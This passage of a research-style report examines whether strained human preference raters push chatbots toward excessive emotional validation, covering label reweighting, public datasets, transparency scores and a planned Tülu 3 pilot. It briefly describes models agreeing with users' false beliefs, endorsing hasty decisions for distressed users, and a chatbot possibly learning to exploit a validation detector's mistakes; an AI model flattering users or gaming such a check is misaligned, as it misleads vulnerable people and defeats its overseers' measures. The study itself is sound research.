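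| Give the affected labels half weight | 1.7 points | About 5% of the statistical information | Much of the bias stays |
| Exclude the affected labels | None | 20% of the labels | Too few labels on crisis topics |
| Halve the affected vendor's share | 1.5 points, in future labels | New contracts and training | The new vendor may have the same conditions |
| Shorten shifts or limit exposure | Unknown, in future labels | More raters for the same output | Strain may take months to fade |

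Giving the affected labels half weight cuts the bias by less than half because it also shrinks the total. The affected labels count as 10,000 out of 90,000, or 11.1%, and 11.1% of 15 points is 1.7. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weights based on each rater's consistency. An auditor of working conditions would instead base the weights on hours or exposure, and choose them by testing the resulting reward models against rested raters' judgments.

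In practice, the auditor will misidentify some labels. If only half of the 20,000 excluded labels were really shifted, and 10,000 shifted labels remain among the other 80,000, the developer has discarded a fifth of its data and removed about a third of the bias, leaving the average 1.9 points too high.

Excluding labels is riskiest when rater strain is correlated with topic. If all the labels on crisis prompts come from raters with high exposure, removing them means the reward model has to generalize to those prompts from comparisons on unrelated topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets. Relabelling is better in that case, provided the developer spreads the work among enough people to avoid repeating the problem. The developer can also reduce the work by relabelling only the crisis pairs in which one response is clearly more validating.

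Mixing vendors reduces bias only if their raters' biases differ. The bias in the combined data is the weighted average of the vendors' biases, so adding a vendor with the same ten-hour shifts and the same prompts leaves it unchanged. If the vendors' working conditions differ, sending some identical response pairs to all of them makes later changes in bias easier to detect.

Shorter shifts can backfire if raters lose pay. Someone paid by the hour who goes from ten hours to six loses 40% of her daily pay, and she may make up the lost hours on another platform, where the vendor would have no record of them. A developer that wants rested raters should keep their daily pay the same and budget for about two-thirds more shifts to cover the same hours.

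Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the labels unchanged and subtracting a penalty from the reward during training whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops such agreement from becoming more common than it was before this stage of training, but they have not tested it in a full training run. Penalizing validation in the same way would require a reliable detector, and the chatbot could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It is also harder to decide how much validation to allow, because a grieving person sometimes needs it, whereas agreeing with a false belief is always a fault.

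A sensible first step is to have rested raters relabel a sample of about 1,500 comparisons, which would cost roughly $1,500 to $15,000 at the same prices. If they make nearly the same choices as the original raters, the developer can keep the old labels. If their choices differ only on crisis prompts, the developer can relabel those comparisons and check the new reward model before paying for anything else.

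The developer need not wait for that result to improve raters' hours and reduce their exposure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present data quality as a reason to improve conditions in addition to the ethical ones, and a rater who has nightmares about her work deserves help even if her labels are perfect. The developer should store labels made after the change separately, so that it can repeat the retraining test on labels from before and after.

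## Auditing from public data and public models

A researcher can download preference datasets and run open models without help from developers or vendors. She can test whether raters' choices in the datasets changed over time or differed between people, and whether the models' answers show the pattern that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to reward. She cannot learn from either source how long the raters had worked or what they had been reading.

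### What the public datasets record

| Dataset | Rater codes | Times | Repeated items | Vendor, pay and exposure | One feasible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Yes | Not among its listed features | At least ten raters on each of more than 2,500 items | Not among its listed features | How alike are one rater's choices? |
| PRISM | Yes | Date and duration of each conversation | Only by chance | Everyone came through Prolific; no exposure history | Do scores change between a person's first and last conversation? |
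| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | No | None, though subsets follow stages of collection | Not identifiable | None | Does the validating response win more often on grief prompts? |
| OpenAI's summary comparisons (2020) | Yes | Batch labels only | Posts recur with different summaries | None for individual labels | Does a worker's taste for longer summaries change between batches? |
| Arena conversations (2023) | Coded visitor IDs | Yes | Only by chance | Unpaid visitors, no vendor | Do choices drift even when nobody sets the hours? |

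Dataset owners sometimes revise their files, so an analyst should check the columns in the version she downloads.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 44% of them come with a written explanation. Because many people judged the same items, an analyst could estimate the correlation among one rater's labels by measuring how far each rater departs from the others' choices and whether she departs in the same direction on other items. The median rater's 67 comparisons carry as much information as 29 independent ones if that correlation is 0.02, and about nine if it is 0.1. The correlation would probably be lower among raters working to a rubric. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk had to assume a different figure, the correlation among different raters who share working conditions, and estimating that would require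 vendor or site codes.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduces the dataset, also shows why an outsider should look at the responses before the labels. The researchers had 21 language models respond to everyday prompts and found that the responses nearly always leaned towards secular values. On average, sets of four responses from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values at once. In their example, a user is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer religious comfort, but their labels can't show this if every response is secular. Similarly, if both responses open with a paragraph of condolences, rested and strained raters may produce the same labels.

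The paper also reports a separate survey of 15,000 people recruited by the polling company YouGov, which an outsider could easily mistake for the dataset's vendor.

In PRISM, each person held up to six conversations with chatbots. Suppose 1,000 people completed both a first and a last conversation, and the change in their scores had a standard deviation of 30 points on the 100-point scale. The average change would have a standard error of about 0.95 points, so a test comparing first and last scores could detect a shift of about 2.7 points. But the study was short and participants chose what to talk about, so its conditions did not resemble two months of ten-hour shifts.

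The OpenAI data are closer to the work an auditor wants to study, because paid contractors made the comparisons and each row has a worker code. Many of the summaries they compared are of Reddit posts about relationship trouble. An analyst could grade the posts for severity and count how many distressing ones each worker had judged in earlier batches, but she would still miss everything the worker read on other projects. The summaries also offer little validation to the people who wrote the posts. A change between batches could also come from better summaries or from feedback to the workers.

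The Arena votes can serve as a comparison because they come from unpaid visitors. If these visitors and paid raters elsewhere increasingly prefer long answers over the same months, changes in the models or in public taste are a more likely cause than shift schedules.

Ghafouri and colleagues list four things a dataset needs before anyone can test whether its labels reflect stable preferences: items repeated across sessions, equivalent items worded differently, a randomised order, and several items per concept from identifiable raters. A team planning a new public dataset could include all four at little cost, and adding a timestamp to each label would let outsiders look for drift.

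### Why a description of the dataset is not enough

Documentation templates include questions about some of the missing facts. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, has questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and upkeep. These include who collected the data, how much they were paid, over what period they worked, and whether viewing any of the content directly might cause anxiety.

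CrowdWorkSheets, a template that Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, focuses on the annotators. Dataset builders use it to report the exact instructions, the platform, the pay and how they chose it, and any risks to annotators, including whether they warned people beforehand. They also describe how annotators could communicate with them.

Suppose a developer fills in both templates and writes that 240 raters at two sites earned between $4 and $15 an hour from March to June. An analyst who adds this information to the labels has to enter the same pay range in every row, so she can't calculate how pay correlates with anything else in the dataset. The range shows that some raters earned nearly four times as much as others, but not which labels the better-paid raters made.

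Comparing whole datasets doesn't solve the problem, because five datasets with five average pay rates give only five data points, and the datasets also differ in rubric, year, language and models.

A good description can still rule out some explanations. If volunteers made all the labels, piece rates can't have affected them. If the description dates a rubric change and the rows have timestamps, the analyst can compare labels from before and after. To test the effect of working conditions, she needs at least a rater code and a few variables for each label, such as hours into the shift and recent exposure. The developer could publish these in broad bands, after the checks against re-identification described earlier.

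### What developers disclose about data work

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, includes an indicator called "Data laborer practices". To meet it, a company has to state how it compensates the workers behind its five largest sources of new human-generated data, where those workers are, and what protections they have.

Wan and colleagues publish company scores for the group of 12 indicators on data acquisition, which includes this one:

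| Company | Data acquisition score |
|---|---|
| IBM | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% |
| Writer | 58% |
| Google, Meta | 33% |
| Anthropic | 25% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 17% |
| OpenAI | 8% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% |

The group average of 31% covers web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data as well as labour, so it doesn't measure labour disclosure alone. IBM met all 12 indicators, so it must have met the one on labour, and the three lowest-scoring companies must have failed it. The group scores don't show whether the other companies met it.

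Low scores partly reflect a lack of cooperation. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's online summary, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Wan and colleagues found that for 59% of the indicators on data, computing and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Disclosure can also decline, as when Meta met an indicator on instructions for creating data in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 scores cover models that were current that May, so they are out of date for most of the companies.

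Even a company with a perfect score would have described its workforce source by source. An outsider would know more about typical pay but would face the same problem as with a datasheet.

Recruitment advertisements sometimes give more information about pay than developers do. Dias found one that offered Americans $25 and Indians $7 for photos and videos of their identity documents. Such advertisements list rates by country, but they use a nickname for the project and don't name the client, so an outsider can't connect them to a dataset. Dias learned about working conditions by contacting workers and joining the groups where they help one another. An outsider could do the same with preference raters and ask when their rules changed, although the raters may risk their jobs by answering.

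### What strained raters might reward

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a test that needs no rater data. If strained raters rewarded a particular kind of answer, and training passed their preference on, the finished chatbot should give more answers of that kind.

They expect raters under sustained strain to favour answers that immediately acknowledge the user's emotion, validate it unconditionally, mirror it, and stay with it for a long time before suggesting anything. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". In the example of the grieving user, Response A fits this pattern more closely than Response B.

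Part of the reasoning comes from attachment theory, a branch of psychology about how people rely on one another for safety. Distressed people seek closeness and reassurance, so a distressed rater may prefer language that provides them. It is uncertain whether the theory applies to rating, because the answer is meant to comfort someone other than the rater. A worn-down rater might also find a long emotional answer tiresome and choose the brief one.

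Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast the pattern with a general rise in warmth. A developer who trains a chatbot to be agreeable might make it warmer about tax forms and bereavement alike, whereas they expect the effect of strained raters to be concentrated on distress. Their five predictions are:

| Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The more disturbing material raters have seen over time, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Private records of individual raters |
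| 2. A model shows the pattern most on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and least on factual questions | Public models |
| 3. Models trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Models, plus knowledge of the raters' conditions |
| 4. On prompts about distress, affected models validate more and redirect less than models trained under standard conditions | The same |
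| 5. On prompts between emotional support and refusal, such as those about suicidal thoughts, affected models offer more support and fewer formulaic refusals | The same |

The paper marks only the first prediction as untestable from outside. In practice, testing the last three also requires private information, because an outsider has to know which models had strained raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that their planned pilot can't test these three as stated.

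### Measuring validation in a model's answers

The validation-to-redirection ratio described earlier can also be calculated for a model's answers, once a program has sorted their sentences into validating, questioning and redirecting moves. An answer with three validating moves and one redirecting move has a ratio of (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2. Adding one to each count avoids division by zero when an answer has no redirecting moves.

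Adding one to each count also makes the ratio depend on length. An answer with three validating moves and one redirecting move has a ratio of 4/2, or 2, while an answer with 30 and ten has a ratio of 31/11, or about 2.8, despite having the same mix. If training makes a chatbot's answers longer, its ratio can therefore rise without any change in the balance between sympathy and advice. An analyst should also report the share of moves that are validating and compare answers of similar length.

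The plan includes several other measures:

| Measure | Predicted result on prompts about distress |
|---|---|
| Unconditional validation phrases per 100 tokens | High, compared with people's replies to the same prompts |
| Hedges, such as "might" or "perhaps" | Few |
| Clinical language, such as coping strategies and referrals to therapy | Little |
| Validation-to-question ratio, (V + 1) / (Q + 1) | Well above 1 |
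| Similarity between the emotion words in the prompt and the answer | High |
| Emotional acknowledgement in the first sentence | Common |
| Position of the first validating sentence | Near the start |
| Refusals on borderline safety prompts | Fewer, and more supportive in tone |

The human replies would come from places such as Reddit's support forums. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that people there validate one another heavily, which could make a chatbot look restrained. They therefore recommend a second comparison with replies closer to clinical practice.

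A lower refusal rate also isn't necessarily an improvement, because the measure counts an answer as a refusal if it mainly sends the user to an outside resource. A chatbot that responds to a suicidal message mainly by giving a crisis line's number would count as refusing, even if a clinician would approve of the response.

### The planned pilot

The pilot would test these measures on the eight-billion-parameter version of the Allen Institute's Tülu 3. The institute published a copy of the model after each of three successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, DPO on preference comparisons, and training on tasks with checkable answers.

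Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to use 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each of the three copies would answer every prompt five times, for a total of 3,000 responses. They also need a second set of answers, generated with different random seeds, to check whether the measures are stable.

| What the pilot checks | Threshold |
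|---|---|
| The program puts sentences and refusals in the same categories as people do | Cohen's kappa above 0.6 |
| Ratios and rates from the program match those from people's sorting | Intraclass correlation above 0.7 |
| A second set of answers gives similar values | Correlation above 0.7, or kappa above 0.6 for categories |
| The gap between distress and neutral prompts differs between copies | More than 0.3 standard deviations, and p below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction |
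| Refusals on borderline prompts differ between copies | Reliable measures, and at least one planned comparison that passes Bonferroni |

Like Randolph's kappa, Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance, but it estimates chance agreement from how often each checker chose each category. For the first two checks, people would sort a fifth of the responses, and the researchers would drop any measure that falls short.

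For the fourth check, the researchers combine the reliable measures into one score, in which higher values mean more of the predicted pattern. Suppose the scores, in standard deviations, come out as follows:

| Copy of the model | Distress prompts | Neutral prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| After, if only answers about distress change | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
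| After, if all answers become warmer | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the gap has grown by 0.35, enough to pass. In the third, the chatbot has become almost as warm about distress as in the second, but the gap has not changed, so the check fails. The threshold applies to a change in either direction, so a pilot could also succeed if preference training weakened the pattern.

The 3,000 responses are not all independent, because many answer the same prompt. Each copy gives 250 answers in each group, five to each of 50 prompts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 250 answers are worth about 83 independent ones. Adding prompts would help more than collecting more answers to each prompt.

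Another check is whether the measures rise and fall together, but some will do so because of how they are defined. The two validation ratios share the same numerator, and an answer with no validating sentence gets both low ratios and the latest possible position for its first validation. Several measures also depend on the same sorting program, so one systematic mistake could change them all. Agreement between measures that the researchers calculate separately, such as hedges and emotional mirroring, would be more convincing.

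As of early October 2026, no results appear to have been published. The text of 30 September still presents the pilot as a plan.

### What else could produce the pattern

Suppose the pilot passes every check, and validation rises mainly on prompts about distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say this would validate the instrument without showing that rater state was the cause. Several other causes could produce the same result:

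| Possible cause | Why it could affect mainly answers about distress | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design | The developer wants the chatbot to comfort upset users | Read its rubrics or published rules for the chatbot |
| Other training data | The example answers include supportive conversations | Retrain without those examples |
| Hidden instructions (a system prompt) | They tell the chatbot how to handle a crisis | Run the model without them |
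| A model judge | The judge prefers validating answers | Have another judge label the same pairs |
| Rested people's preferences | Most people think a grieving user needs more sympathy | Ask rested raters to compare the answers |

The last cause is the hardest to rule out with the output test. Few people want as much sympathy in an answer about train times as in one about bereavement, so a model that learned perfectly from well-rested raters could pass the same checks. Ruling out uniform warmth is therefore a weak test, because it leaves most of the serious alternatives open. The size of the effect could help only if someone knew how much validation rested raters would have chosen.

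Models differ in how they respond to upset users. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026) tested six commercial models on requests with the same key facts but different emotional content. On average, the models endorsed hasty decisions more strongly when the user was distressed, with the mean score from an independent judge model rising from 27.9 with neutral wording to 41.8 with distress. The score rose by 25.2 points for Google's Gemini Pro but did not change significantly for Anthropic's Claude Opus.

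The design would improve the pilot, although endorsing a hasty decision isn't the same as validating a feeling. Prompts about grief and prompts for factual information differ in topic as well as emotion, so they call for different answers. Asking the same question with and without signs of distress removes much of the difference in topic. It still wouldn't explain why one company's model reacts more to distress than another's. Someone could compare the six models by how their vendors treat raters if those facts were public, but the comparison would prove little with so few models and so many other differences between the companies.

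### When the judge is another model

GPT-4o rated the new comparisons for Tülu 3, so tired human raters couldn't have caused a rise in validation after DPO through those comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore also use the pilot to test whether a judge's style passes to a model through its ratings. GPT-4o is an interesting case because many users found it unusually warm and objected when OpenAI retired it.

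GPT-4o also wrote some of the example answers for the first stage, so the first copy may already have GPT-4o's style. The pilot can therefore measure only what preference training adds. If validation rises by 0.2 standard deviations in the first stage and 0.1 in the second, the comparison will show only the second increase.

The Allen Institute has published Tülu 3's preference data, so an outsider can check whether the labels favour validating responses before testing any model's answers. Suppose one response is more validating than the other in each of 400 pairs about grief or loneliness, and the more validating response has the higher rating in 232 of them, or 58%. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so this would be good evidence that the labels favour validation. The more validating responses might also be longer or more accurate, so the analyst should adjust for length and accuracy.

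In a stronger test, the researcher has a different model judge the same responses, then trains two copies of a model from the same starting point, one on each judge's labels. Since the prompts and responses are identical, any difference between the copies beyond ordinary variation between training runs must come from the labels. If only the copy trained on GPT-4o's labels becomes more validating about grief, GPT-4o's preferences have passed to it. Those preferences could have come from OpenAI's design decisions, its training data or its raters, and the experiment can't distinguish between these sources.

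The third copy of Tülu 3 can show whether such an effect lasts. Its final stage of training added no new preference labels, although one component started from a reward model trained on preference data. If the extra validation disappears at that stage, later training can remove an effect that a judge introduced. If the pilot finds no extra validation at any stage, the measures have failed to detect the pattern in this family of models, but models trained on human raters' preferences could still show it.
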